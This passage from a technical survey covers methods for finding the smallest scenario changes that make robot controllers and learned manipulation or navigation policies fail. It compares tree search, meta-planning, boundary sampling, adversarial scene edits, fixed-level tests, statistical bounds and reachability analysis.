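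Both of these problems have only two quantities, and the surrogate would work poorly on the navigation arena, which has thirty. It assumes that the correlation between two scenarios falls as exp(−distance/0.9). With 30 independent quantities, two random scenarios are typically 7.7 spreads apart, which makes the correlation about 0.0002, so the result of one rollout gives almost no information about another. A length scale longer than 0.9 helps only if the outcome varies smoothly. The surrogate also uses the same length scale for every quantity, whether in degrees or nautical miles, so the tester should rescale them first. Fitting time grows with the cube of the number of rollouts, so ten times as many rollouts take about 1,000 times as long to fit.

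The method also works when outcomes are random, as with an RRT planner, but the failure it reports then needs the usual reruns with fresh random samples.

### Continuing from saved simulations

A *tree search* saves computation by continuing earlier simulations instead of restarting them. *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* (Bak, Betz and colleagues, 2021) applies this to simulated racing cars, using the tree search RRT to test five other path planners. Two cars run the same planner on one track, with the opponent starting in front. Each second, the search makes the opponent drive either 20% faster or 20% slower than its planner commands.

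The search works in a plane whose axes are the tested car's progress round the track and the opponent's lead. It picks a random point in the plane, with the cars no more than 5% of a lap apart, and finds the closest saved simulation state. From there, it simulates one second with a faster opponent and one with a slower opponent, then saves both results. Trying both options for second 40 therefore takes two simulated seconds, rather than the 80 needed to start both runs from the beginning.

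All five planners crashed. For a planner that steers towards the widest gap ahead, RRT found 52 distinct crashes and random testing found 21. The counts depend on the settings of the program that groups crashes by location, and 35 of the 52 belonged to no group. For some planners, RRT found tens to hundreds of times more crashes in the second half of the track. Random runs start at the beginning of the track and stop at the first crash, so they probably often end before the second half.

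Bak and colleagues chose not to guide the search by a failure margin. Fast racing cars normally drive close to the edge of the track, so a small margin isn't a sign that the controller is about to fail.

The search was meant to find many different crashes and does not prioritise small disturbances. The opponent never drives at its normal speed, so under the Euclidean distance the size of the disturbance depends only on how long the run lasts. To find the smallest disturbance that causes a crash, the tester would add normal speed as a third option and always extend the saved state with the smallest total deviation so far. The first crash this search reaches would then have the smallest disturbance possible with those three options.

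Exhaustive tree search gives a guarantee that none of the sampling methods can offer, but the computation grows quickly. Over 30 seconds, 34,281 sequences change the opponent's speed in at most three of those seconds. Running each sequence from the start takes about 1.03 million simulated seconds, while sharing their common beginnings takes 270,660. If no sequence causes a crash, the tester has ruled out every failure with three or fewer changes of the tested size. A change of a different size, such as 10%, could still cause a failure. The guarantee also requires a deterministic simulator and saved states that include the controller's memory.

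### Changing the scenario and resimulating only part of it

The racing method needs disturbances that it can introduce during the run. If the scenario consists of obstacle positions fixed beforehand, there is nothing to change halfway. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, get round this with *meta-planning*. Each node in their tree is a complete scenario with its rollout, and each branch is a change to the scenario. Their RRT version works as follows:

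1. Simulate a random scenario and make it the root of the tree.
2. In 80% of rounds, choose the node whose rollout came closest to failing. In the rest, draw a random scenario and choose the node most similar to it.
3. Move a random subset of that node's obstacles.
4. Find the first moment at which the change would alter a sensor reading, and resume the simulation there.
5. Add the new scenario and rollout to the tree. Stop if the rollout failed.

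The program recomputes the sensor readings along the old path to find that moment. This takes less computation than repeating the simulation because it does not run the controller or the physics. Every node has a complete rollout, so the method can also detect when a robot never reaches its goal, which cannot be determined from any single moment.

In the experiments, a car with a policy trained by reinforcement learning drives along a winding track with three small obstacles. The car's laser scanner reaches 2 units and the longest track extends 22 units, so moving an obstacle near the end leaves most of the run unchanged. The table gives averages over 20 searches. A control loop is one cycle of sensing and steering.

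| Method | Tests, short track | Tests, long track | Control loops, long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 84 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Meta-planning, simplified RRT | 57 | 110 | 7,518 |
| Meta-planning, full RRT | 72 | 120 | 8,250 |

The simplified version compares scenarios only by their obstacles. The full version also compares the car's paths, so it has to simulate each random scenario in step 2, which cancels the benefit.

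On the long track, simplified RRT needed 65% fewer control loops than uniform sampling. Most of the reduction came from running fewer tests. Resuming simulations partway also shortened each test by roughly a quarter, from 91 loops to about 68.

Meta-planning's lead over Bayesian optimisation is less certain. If the number of tests varies between searches as much as it does under uniform sampling, the difference of 46 tests on the long track is about one standard error. Bayesian optimisation also ran with its package's default settings, and it treated two scenarios as different even when the only change was that two of the three identical obstacles had swapped places. Elimelech and colleagues say that meta-planning will not always beat other methods.

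The tester saves nothing with a planner that starts with a complete map, because moving any obstacle changes the planner's input at once. Moving the table divider never changes the input of the reinforcement-learned arm policy discussed earlier, so the tester also has to check when the arm would first touch the divider.

The tree search begins at a random scenario and stops at its first failure. It moves each chosen obstacle by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2 units, on a track only 1.6 units wide. To look for the nearest failure, the tester would start at the nominal scenario, use much smaller moves and continue after the first failure, rejecting any scenario farther from the nominal one than the nearest failure found so far. Unlike a single random walk, the tree keeps every earlier scenario, so the search can return to one if a later branch produces no failure.

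### Sampling where success turns to failure

The methods above search for individual failures. *ROBOGATE* instead maps how the success rate changes across its eight parameters, so one set of rollouts can be reused for many nominal scenarios. It tests a scripted pick-and-place controller.

The first stage spreads 10,000 scenarios evenly over the eight parameters for a Franka Panda arm. Another 10,000 cover five parameters for a UR5e arm with a suction gripper. The second stage runs 10,000 more scenarios on the Franka. To choose them, the program divides each continuous parameter's range into ten bins and finds the bins where 30% to 70% of first-stage runs succeeded. It then samples within the ranges that these bins span and reserves 30% of the runs for slippery, heavy objects. All 30,000 runs took under 14 hours on one workstation.

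The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of first-stage runs and 63.9% of second-stage runs. The AUC of a statistical model of failure risk then rose slightly, from 0.754 to 0.780. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success.

The evidence in *ROBOGATE* that concentrating the samples helped is weak. *ROBOGATE* gives the same figure, 0.754, for the first stage alone and for 20,000 evenly spread runs, so it is unclear whether anyone ran the comparison with equal numbers of runs. The figure for sampling only near the boundary, 0.760, is an estimate. The second stage covered 31.1% of the transition zone, less than the roughly 40% expected from even sampling within the narrowed ranges.

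Choosing bins one parameter at a time can also miss much of the boundary. Suppose a robot fails whenever two parameters, each between 0 and 1, add up to more than 1. The selected bins run from 0.3 to 0.7 for both parameters, forming a square that contains only 40% of the boundary. If the failure nearest to a nominal scenario lies outside this square, the second stage will not find it.

From the Franka runs, *ROBOGATE* derives a formula for the friction μ at which half the attempts succeed with an object of mass m:

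μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

For a 1-kilogram object this gives 0.82, although the accompanying text has 0.62. For a 0.5-kilogram object with friction 0.7, the underlying model predicts 60% success, falling to 50% if friction drops to 0.56 or the mass rises to 0.80 kilograms. The formula averages over the other six parameters, so these figures suggest which changes to test first but are not tolerances for a particular layout with known obstacles and a known shape.

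*ROBOGATE* also tests seven learned policies that act on images and instructions, using a separate set of 68 scenarios. The scripted controller succeeded in all 68 and the learned policies in none. Because the learned policies failed even in the 20 nominal scenarios, there is no smallest failure-causing change to search for. One of them, GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in another simulator. The two simulators differ in physics, rendering, objects and cameras, so the result does not show which difference caused the failures or how small a change would have been enough.

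### Matching the method to the situation

The rollout counts below come from the experiments and examples above, which used different robots and failure rules, so they are only a rough guide to how many rollouts each method needs.

| Situation | Method | Rollouts | Guarantee | Variety of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester has a failure and wants a smaller one | Direct optimiser with bisection | About 8 per direction | None | One failure |
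| Disturbances unfold over time and the simulator is fast | Adaptive stress testing | 10,000 to 100,000 | None | Low |
| Rollouts are slow and only a few quantities vary | Bayesian safety validation | 90 to 1,000 | None | Moderate |
| A few fixed disturbances, in a deterministic simulator that can save its state | Tree search in order of deviation | 270,660 simulated seconds for up to three changes in 30 seconds | No smaller failure among the listed disturbances | All failures up to the chosen size |
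| The same simulator, with too many combinations to try | RRT over saved states | A few thousand simulated seconds | None | High |
| Obstacles stay fixed during the run and the robot senses only nearby ones | Meta-planning | 60 to 120 to the first failure | None | One failure per search |
| Many nominal scenarios share the same few parameters | Boundary sampling | 20,000 per robot | None; gives estimated success rates | High |
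| The tester wants to know which kinds of failure are common | Markov chain Monte Carlo | 10,000 or more | Correct proportions in the long run | High if the walks move between groups |

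## Small changes that break learned navigation and manipulation policies

Researchers have searched for small changes that make neural-network policies fail, but few have looked for the smallest. Some include the size of the change in the objective, some limit it, and others test a few fixed levels. A failure found at a fixed level or within a limit shows only that the smallest change that causes failure is no larger than that level or limit.

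### Editing what the camera sees

An early attempt to include size is cGen, a neural network that edits camera images so that a controller behaves differently. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, train it to minimise

loss = α × (change to the image) + β × (how unrealistic the image looks) + γ × (error in the controller's output).

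For the middle term, a second network learns to distinguish edited images from real ones, which pushes cGen towards changes that could happen in the scene, such as an extra object, and away from the invisible pixel patterns of an adversarial attack. The last term compares the controller's output with the output that the tester requests.

In one experiment, a PR2 robot moves its hand to a red cube by way of other objects on a table. It may move to the next object only if that object is close enough, so one wide gap stops it. cGen requires gradients, which the PR2's controller cannot supply, so Smith and Ramamoorthy trained a neural network to imitate the controller and applied cGen to the network. For one scene with a wide gap, cGen drew a green cube in the gap. An edit that works on the network may not work on the original controller, so they set up the real scene to match, and the hand reached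 its target.

This edit turns a failure into a success, whereas a nearest-failure search looks for a change that turns a success into a failure. A short distance is good in the first case, because a small repair is enough, but bad in the second. The two are easy to mix up. Smith and Ramamoorthy take small edits as a sign that a controller recovers easily, but *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (Remman and Lekkas, 2025) describes the same work as taking large edits as a sign of robustness.

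Large edits can also be a bad sign. Smith and Ramamoorthy trained three controllers to predict a wheeled robot's path from overhead images of a simulated oil platform. The first learned from demonstrations with cones and barriers, the second from demonstrations with only cones, and the third from demonstrations with no obstacles. All three reacted about equally to random noise in the images. When cGen looked for edits that would redirect them, it did worst on the third controller. The edits were large, and the controller's outputs still didn't match the request. Smith and Ramamoorthy attribute this to the controller's failure to respond to obstacles. A tester who took large edits as evidence of robustness would rank this controller first, although it would presumably drive into barriers.

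### Adding obstacles to a laser scan

Remman and Lekkas study a policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that steers a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot3 to a goal. The policy takes in 180 laser distances, one every 2 degrees, along with the direction and distance of the goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. For comparison, Remman and Lekkas also ran DiCE, an existing tool that changes each input separately, and got scans that looked like noise. Scans of a real room look different because neighbouring laser beams often hit the same object, so their readings change together.

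One method places virtual circles and rectangles around the robot and calculates the scan they would produce. Six numbers describe each obstacle's type, position, orientation and size. A genetic algorithm then searches for a layout that makes the policy output a chosen action, such as reversing. In each of up to 100 generations, it keeps the best of 100 layouts, then combines and mutates them.

The algorithm can also favour scans close to the original, although the published formula, presumably through a misprint, has two minus signs that cancel, so it favours scans that differ more. Remman and Lekkas gave this preference a weight of zero in both of their tests with the real robot. With that weight, the algorithm can stop as soon as a layout produces the requested action, so these tests did not look for the smallest sufficient change.

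In the first test, the floor was clear and the goal lay straight ahead. Remman and Lekkas searched for scenes that would make the robot reverse. The resulting scenes they show have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they placed a cardboard box to match one of these scenes, the robot began by reversing.

In the second test, the researchers tried to make the robot crash. With a large box in front of the robot, the policy reversed to the left, so they searched for scenes that would make it drive forward instead. The layout they picked had even more obstacles in front, which made little sense to them, but they tried it by adding a small box slightly to the right of the large one. The robot drove forward at first, but then moved back and forth, turned right and went around both boxes.

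The search was right about the first action, odd as it looked, but one forward action doesn't show that the robot will collide. A policy makes a new decision at every step, so a scene that changes one decision may not change the outcome of the run. To find failures, the search would have to score complete rollouts. It could need up to 10,000 of them, while the current version runs the network only once per layout.

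The method is better at revealing a policy's biases. With a virtual box 2.5 metres ahead, the policy turned left. Remman and Lekkas then searched for single obstacles that would make it turn right, this time giving some weight to closeness, and all 100 results had the obstacle on the left. The policy evidently turns left unless something is in the way, a bias like the one in the RoCUS imitation policy.

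### Deforming the object

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for object deformations that make a trained robot-arm policy fail. They mark some points on the object's surface as handles, which the search can move, and others as anchors, which stay fixed. The rest of the surface follows smoothly. A person can choose the handles, or a vision-language model can suggest them from pictures of the object.

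In each round, the search moves a random subset of the handles, runs the policy on each new shape from many starting positions, and builds the next round from the shapes with the lowest success rates. It uses no gradients. In the basic version, the objective is the success rate alone, so the search does not penalize larger deformations as long as the shape remains plausible. A second version limits the average distance that the handles move. If a shape exceeds the limit, the program shrinks all its handle movements by the same factor. Because the limit applies to the average, one of five handles can move 10 millimetres under a 2-millimetre limit if the other four stay still.

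The table shows the average drop in success rate as a percentage of the success rate for the original object. The two searches in each row chose their handles in the same way.

| Task | Drop without a limit | Drop with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76% | 58% |
| Opening a drawer | 99% | 45% |
| Inserting a plug, state-based policy | 74% | 61% |
| Inserting a plug, point-cloud policy | 72% | 43% |

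The two plug policies normally succeed in 96% and 86% of attempts. The search without a limit cut these rates to about 25% and 24%, and the search with a limit cut them to about 38% and 49%. Goel and colleagues call a failure catastrophic if it cuts the success rate by at least half. With the limit, the drops for the drawer and the point-cloud policy were smaller than that.

Failures also turned up without much searching. In the grasping task, random movements of the suggested handles gave a worst-case drop of 65%, compared with 76% for the full search. If failing shapes are this common, the nearest one is probably much closer to the original than those Goel and colleagues report. They report how much each shape changed, but their measure depends only on the angles of the surface's triangles, so a bottle enlarged to twice its size would count as unchanged.

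They then 3D-printed some of the shapes. On a Franka arm, the success rate fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver, with 20 trials per shape. The robot gripped the screwdriver poorly, and the bottle slipped. On another arm, deformed plugs twisted in the gripper when they touched the socket.

For two of the deformed plugs, Goel and colleagues trained a separate copy of the state-based policy further, on that plug and the original together. These are the success rates before and after:

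| Plug | Simulation, before | Simulation, after | Real arm, before | Real arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deformed plug | 25% | 87.8% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Second deformed plug | 45% | 93.8% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Original, with the policy trained on the first | 96% | 87.5% | 90% | 85% |
| Original, with the policy trained on the second | 96% | 96% | 90% | 95% |

Goel and colleagues report a gain of up to 60 percentage points, though the gain on the first plug is slightly larger in both settings. After they trained the point-cloud policy on five deformed plugs at once, it improved on those plugs from 31.3% to 81.3%. These results show that a policy of the same kind can learn to insert the deformed plugs, so the failures were avoidable.

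After the policy was trained on the first deformed plug, its simulated success with the original plug fell by 8.5 points, although Goel and colleagues describe it as preserved. They also report results for each of the two state-based policies only on the original plug and its own deformed plug. The policy may have become more tolerant in general or just learned one more shape, and a new search on the retrained policy would show which.

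A tester could get closer to the nearest failure by taking a failing shape and scaling down all its handle movements by the same factor, which the program can already do. Five rounds of bisection on that factor would locate a switch between success and failure to within about 3% of the original deformation. Each round needs enough rollouts to estimate a success rate.

### Learning where failures concentrate

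Colours, materials and objects' identities are harder to put on a scale than the movement of a handle. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to arrange such variations by outcome. The network turns the image and a short text description from each recorded rollout into a point in a 512-dimensional space. Training pulls rollouts with the same outcome together and pushes successes and failures apart. A reinforcement-learning agent then searches this space for failures. At each step, it uses the outcome of the nearest recorded rollout instead of running the robot.

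Distance in this learned space is a poor measure of deviation, because training pushes two scenes apart if the policy succeeds in one and fails in the other, even if they look nearly identical. A small test with a cube-lifting policy fits this pattern. Sagar and colleagues dimmed a red light in four steps, and the policy failed at the two brightest settings and succeeded at the three dimmer ones. The steps had lengths of 0.22, 0.35, 0.07 and 0.11 in the learned space, and the outcome changed at the longest one. The agent's reward penalizes distance from recorded rollouts, not from a nominal scenario.

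RoboMD is therefore more useful for ranking changes by how likely they are to cause a failure. When Sagar and colleagues gave it pairs of one success and one failure, it ranked the failure as riskier about 81% of the time on average across three tasks. Guessing would score 50%, and the best vision-language model they compared, GPT-4o with five examples, scored 54%. On 21 changes absent from its training data, RoboMD's accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks.

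Such a ranking can reduce the data needed for retraining. Retraining the cube-lifting policy on the top-ranked failures raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%, while retraining on all known failures took about seven times as much data and reached only 85.5%. A tester looking for the nearest failure could search along the top-ranked changes that have a physical scale, such as brightness.

### Placing a hazard in the robot's path

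*Vision-language-action models* are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output motions. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests six of them by adding one hazard to a scene the policy normally handles. A run counts as unsafe if the robot does something dangerous, such as picking up a knife, even if it completes its task.

Zhang and colleagues record where the robot's hand travels, grasps and oscillates in normal runs, then place the hazard in one of those areas. If the intended unsafe behaviour doesn't occur, the program moves the hazard 1 centimetre towards the hand's path and runs the policy again, for up to ten iterations.

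The hazard therefore moves by no more than about 10 centimetres, but this is not the distance from a safe scene to an unsafe one, because the search starts with the hazard already in the robot's way, at a spot where a stand-in policy has behaved unsafely. The main change to the scene is the added object. A nearest-failure search could instead start with the object at the edge of the table, where the robot ignores it, and look for the smallest move that makes the robot behave unsafely.

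The intended unsafe behaviour occurred in 64.9% of cases for OpenVLA, the weakest of the six policies, and in 95.5% for π0.5. When Zhang and colleagues reran the finished scenes on the policies used to find them, a single run was unsafe only 46% to 71% of the time. The search stops at the first unsafe run, so it probably keeps some scenes where the policy was unsafe by chance. The initial, unadjusted scenes already led to unsafe behaviour in 39% to 57% of runs.

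More capable policies behaved unsafely more often. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completes 97.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5% for the original, but its rate of unsafe behaviour was 90.5%, compared with 64.9%. This may be partly because a robot has to reach a hazard before it can misuse it, and weaker policies reach hazards less often. A low rate of unsafe behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe.

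Zhang and colleagues argue that the tasks remain possible because only the hazard changes. However, in one of their ten groups of scenes, none of the six policies completed the task in any run. The researchers say this happened because the policies went for the hazard instead of the right object. That is plausible, but a reference planner could confirm that there was a safe way to do those tasks.

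The problem also occurs on real robots. On Franka arms, the policies π0 and π0.5 completed three pick-and-place tasks more than 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then placed a knife on the target object or cups along the route. The robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of runs.

### Testing at fixed levels

In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose the sizes of the changes in advance. They test GR00T N1.5, another vision-language-action model, on four simulated household tasks, including stacking bowls and washing lettuce. They pair each changed run with an unchanged one that has the same starting conditions and random seed, to see which individual runs end differently.

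Each type and level of change has 80 pairs. The unchanged run succeeded in 59 of them and failed in 21. Each table entry gives the number of successes that became failures, then the number of failures that became successes.

| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 80%, 60% or 40% of normal | 7 / 6 | 5 / 7 | 10 / 8 |
| External camera turned by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | 4 / 4 | 21 / 6 | 18 / 7 |
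| Robot base displaced, with a spread of 2, 5 or 10 cm, and turned | 14 / 8 | 19 / 7 | 24 / 3 |
| Images blurred, with a width of 1, 2 or 4 | 22 / 7 | 44 / 3 | 59 / 0 |

Turning the camera by up to 2 degrees left the average success rate unchanged but turned four successes into failures. In each of those four episodes, the smallest turn that causes failure is therefore at most 2 degrees. Unpaired tests cannot reveal this. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* reports a 15-point fall for SmolVLA, which is also a net figure. It could mean 15 new failures in every 100 runs, or 25 new failures and 10 new successes.

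In dimmer light, about as many runs changed from failure to success as from success to failure. Some runs may be so marginal that any disturbance can change the outcome. Wang and colleagues could test this by changing only the random seed. If a similar number of outcomes changed, the dimmer light would explain little of the original effect. The nearest failure would then depend partly on the seed, as it does with an RRT planner.

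For the camera and the robot base, Wang and colleagues keep the same random direction at all three levels and change only the size, so each episode tests three points along one line. If the policy succeeds at level 1 and fails at level 2, the outcome must change at some size between them. The policy could also fail at a size below level 1, because a policy can fail after a small change and succeed after a larger one. With the camera, level 2 made 21 previously successful runs fail and level 3 only 18, so at least three runs failed after the smaller turn but succeeded after the larger one.

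Wang and colleagues also record how many steps of the task the robot completed. The mildest blur and the level 2 camera turn both lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. With the blur, 36% of the new failures came before the robot had completed the first step, compared with 19% for the camera turn. With the strongest blur, all of the new failures came before the first step was complete. The number of completed steps could serve as a rough failure margin because it varies among failed runs. It does not help with successful runs, where a search for a first failure most needs guidance.

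These results cover only one policy. Wang and colleagues also tried SmolVLA and π0, but SmolVLA succeeded once and π0 twice in 40 runs with no changes to the scenario. Like the learned policies in ROBOGATE, they had no working nominal scenario to start from.

The three levels could start a nearest-failure search. If a run succeeds with the camera turned by 2 degrees and fails at 6 degrees, four more rollouts along the same line would locate the change from success to failure to within a quarter of a degree. The camera has only two angles to vary, so the tester could repeat this in 16 evenly spaced directions with about 80 rollouts per episode. The smallest failing turn found would usually be a much tighter upper limit on the smallest turn that causes failure than the first level that failed.

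## Checking that a reported failure is real and that none lies nearer

A failing scenario gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure. A few dozen more rollouts can usually lower that bound. A lower bound, a distance within which nothing fails, is much harder to establish because it covers scenarios nobody has run.

### Shrinking the failure

The tester should first repeat the rollout from the saved scenario, with the same seed and a freshly started simulator. If the failure disappears, it depended on something the scenario file doesn't record, such as simulator state left over from an earlier run. Controllers that act randomly also need reruns with new seeds, as described earlier.

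Next, the tester should use the one-at-a-time method from the Markov chain search to reset the quantities that aren't needed for the failure, before bisecting. In the earlier example with 30 quantities, only one of which mattered, a typical failing sample was 5.9 from nominal. Bisecting straight towards nominal shrinks all 30 deviations by the same factor and stops at about 5.0. Resetting the 29 irrelevant quantities and then bisecting gives the true minimum of 2.

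Resetting thirty quantities one at a time takes thirty rollouts. If only one of them causes the failure, the tester can find it faster by repeatedly resetting half of the remaining candidates at once, which takes five rounds of at most two rollouts each.

The order in which deviations are reset can change the result. In the earlier worked example, the controller fails if the obstacle moves at least 2 spreads or the target drops at least 3. Suppose the search returns a scenario with an obstacle shift of 2.5 and a target drop of 3.5. Resetting the obstacle first leaves the target failure, which bisection shrinks to 3, while resetting the target first leaves the obstacle failure, which shrinks to 2. Starting with the largest deviation finds the nearer failure here, but this is only a rule of thumb, so it is worth trying several orders.

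Some changes cause a failure only in combination. Suppose two obstacles have each moved 3 centimetres towards each other, and the robot gets stuck once the gap between them has narrowed by 4 centimetres. Resetting either obstacle lets the robot through, so the failure needs both changes. Bisection can still shrink each move to 2 centimetres, which gives a Euclidean distance of 2.8 centimetres from the original scenario. If distance is instead the number of changes, moving one obstacle 4 centimetres is a nearer failure, but this procedure cannot find it because it never makes a change larger.

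The last step is to bisect the remaining deviation. Halving a 0.8-metre deviation ten times locates a switch between success and failure to within 0.8 millimetres. Halving further is pointless once the interval is smaller than the simulator's error.

With a random planner, each bisection step compares an estimated failure rate with a threshold, and some comparisons will be wrong. If each comparison has a 5% chance of error, all ten are right only 60% of the time, and an early mistake sends the search into the wrong half. The tester should therefore re-estimate the failure rate, with fresh seeds, at the two scenarios where the bisection ends.

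### When success and failure alternate along the line

Bisection finds one point where the outcome switches between success and failure, but others may lie closer to the nominal scenario. Suppose an obstacle slides sideways across the navigation arena. After 3 centimetres it closes the gap the robot was using, and the robot gets stuck. After 20 centimetres it has opened a gap on its other side, and the robot gets through again. After 50 centimetres it blocks that route too.

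A tester who bisects from a failure at 80 centimetres tries 40 (success), then 60 (failure), and so on, and ends at 50 centimetres. This search misses the nearest failure on the same line, which is at 3 centimetres. In practice, a controller can fail at a small change and succeed at a larger one, as happened with the camera turns in RoboCasa-Shift.

The tester checks by scanning the stretch that bisection skipped. Here, rollouts at 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres would reveal the failure at 10, and a new bisection between 0 and 10 would find the switch at 3. The tester then scans again below 3. An evenly spaced scan catches any failing stretch longer than its spacing but can miss a shorter one. The failure margins help the tester decide where to look more closely. If the time left drops sharply at one point of the scan and recovers at the next, a few extra rollouts around that point are worthwhile.

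### What 300 successes can show

Suppose a tester draws 300 scenarios uniformly from the ball of scenarios within distance R of the nominal one, and none fails. If a share p of the ball fails, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% at p = 1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the ball fails. The draws must be independent, so successive steps of a random walk don't qualify. Corso and colleagues give Hoeffding's inequality for this, which is more general but only limits the share to 7.8% with these numbers.

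Neither figure bounds the distance to the nearest failure, because the failing 1% can lie anywhere in the ball, including right beside the nominal scenario. This gap is serious when many quantities vary. In 30 dimensions, the ball of radius R/2 contains (1/2)³⁰ of the volume, about one billionth, and the closest of 300 draws typically lies 0.82R from the nominal scenario. A controller that failed in every scenario within 0.8R, except the nominal one, would fail in only 0.12% of the ball and would have a 69% chance of passing all 300 tests.

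Sampling shell by shell removes this bias towards the edge. The tester picks a radius, draws a random direction and runs the scenario at that point, with the same number of draws for each shell. If none of the runs fails with ten shells and 300 draws in each, the tester can be 95% confident that the failing share is at most about 1.8% in every shell. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 528 draws per shell.

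But random directions can still miss a failure that requires one particular change. For the controller that fails when z₁ is at least 2, about 20% of directions on the shell at distance 2.5 lead to a failure when there are two quantities, but only about one in 30 million do when there are 30. Shell sampling therefore detects failures that occur in many directions, while a guided search is better for finding those that occur in only a few.

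Agreement between independent searches is also evidence, and the same formula applies. If ten searches from randomly chosen starting points all end at the same failure, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 26% of such starting points lead to a nearer one. With thirty searches, the figure is 9.5%. These figures do not account for failures that the search method cannot reach from any of its usual starting points.

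When only a few quantities vary, a grid gives a stronger result. Corso and colleagues describe *dispersion*, the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested scenario. For the grid of arm targets suggested earlier, with a spacing of 2.5 centimetres, the dispersion is about 2.2 centimetres. If a deterministic controller succeeds at every grid point, no failing region inside the grid can contain a ball of that radius, though smaller failing regions remain possible. For the arena's thirty coordinates, even three values per coordinate would need 206 trillion rollouts.

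A known limit on how fast the failure margin can change would also rule out small pockets of failure. If the nominal margin is 4 centimetres and a 1-centimetre change of scenario never lowers it by more than 1 centimetre, no failure lies within 4 centimetres of the nominal scenario. That reasoning worked for the arm policy that cannot sense the table divider. For a controller that reacts to obstacles, such a limit is usually unknown, and a sudden change of route would violate it.

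### Certifying a set of starting conditions

When failures are rare, most rollouts from uniformly sampled starting conditions don't find one. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) concentrate rollouts where failures are likely and still obtain a bound that holds with a stated confidence. A *viable initial set* is a set of starting conditions from which the controller meets its specification. Engineers often compute this set from a simplified model, so the controller may fail from some of those conditions under more realistic dynamics.

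The method first explores the set by using a Gaussian process to choose rollouts near the predicted failure boundary, then encloses the region where failures seem likely. It draws new scenarios from a mixture, taking a share q from the suspected region and the rest from the original distribution. To correct for oversampling the suspected region, it weights each failure by the scenario's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the mixture. Because a share 1 − q comes from the original distribution, no weight exceeds 1/(1 − q).

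With N rollouts, the failure probability is at most

Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / N) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)(1 − q)),

except with probability δ. Z̄ is the average weight, counting successes as zero, and V is the variance of these values. If the suspected region is accurate, V is small and the bound tightens quickly.

In the first test, a car has to brake behind another car. Dietrich and colleagues computed the set by assuming that the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated it braking at only 3. About 0.85% of the set failed, in a thin region near its edge. With N rollouts, the gap between the bound and the true value shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, compared with roughly 1/√N for plain sampling, so ten times as many rollouts cut the gap by a factor of about ten instead of about three.

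In the second test, a quadrotor with twelve state variables had to stay within a band of altitudes. With a million rollouts and δ set to one in a million, the new bound was 1.38% and the plain binomial bound was 1.43%. The true value was about 1.37%. The new bound is closer, but the difference would affect few decisions. The suspected region missed some failures, but the bound remains valid even then because the mixture still samples the whole set.

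For a small test without failures, the older binomial calculation gives a tighter upper bound on the failure rate than the new formula. With 300 rollouts, q = 0.15 and 95% confidence, the binomial bound is 1%, while the new formula gives 3.4%.

Both bounds limit how much of the set fails, but they don't limit how close the nearest failure can be to a nominal starting point. The map of suspected failures is more useful for finding nearby failures. A tester can start a nearest-failure search from it, or remove the suspected region from the set and certify the rest with new rollouts.

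### Proving that nothing in a region fails

*Reachability analysis* can give a true lower bound. The software takes a box of starting points and computes, step by step, a region certain to contain every resulting trajectory. If that region never touches the obstacle, no starting point in the box leads to a collision. If it does touch, the result is inconclusive, because the computed region is larger than the true one. Splitting the box into smaller boxes makes the region tighter but takes longer.

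Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on twelve systems controlled by neural networks. In the task closest to robot navigation, a robot starts near the point (3, 3), has to avoid a square obstacle and must be in the goal region after 6 seconds. One controller comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. The other comes from training on whole sets of states, to make it easier to verify. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove that every start in the box succeeds:

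| System | Starting box | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, ordinary training | Position ±0.1 | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Navigation, set-based training | Position ±0.1 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | Position and velocity ±0.4 | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | Position 70 to 106, velocity ±0.28 | No proof | No result listed | No proof |

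For the navigation robot, the nearest failing start is therefore more than 0.1 units from (3, 3) under the maximum distance, if nothing else varies. The controller's inputs are the robot's position, heading and speed, so moving the obstacle does not change the robot's motion. The same computation thus shows that the obstacle can safely move as far as the gap between it and the computed region.

If the controller senses its obstacles, the tester can add their positions to the starting box as state variables that never change, as Dietrich and colleagues do for uncertain parameters. The number of boxes grows quickly as coordinates are added. CROWN-Reach split the two position coordinates into 640 boxes for the ordinary controller. Splitting each of the arena's thirty coordinates once would produce about a billion boxes.

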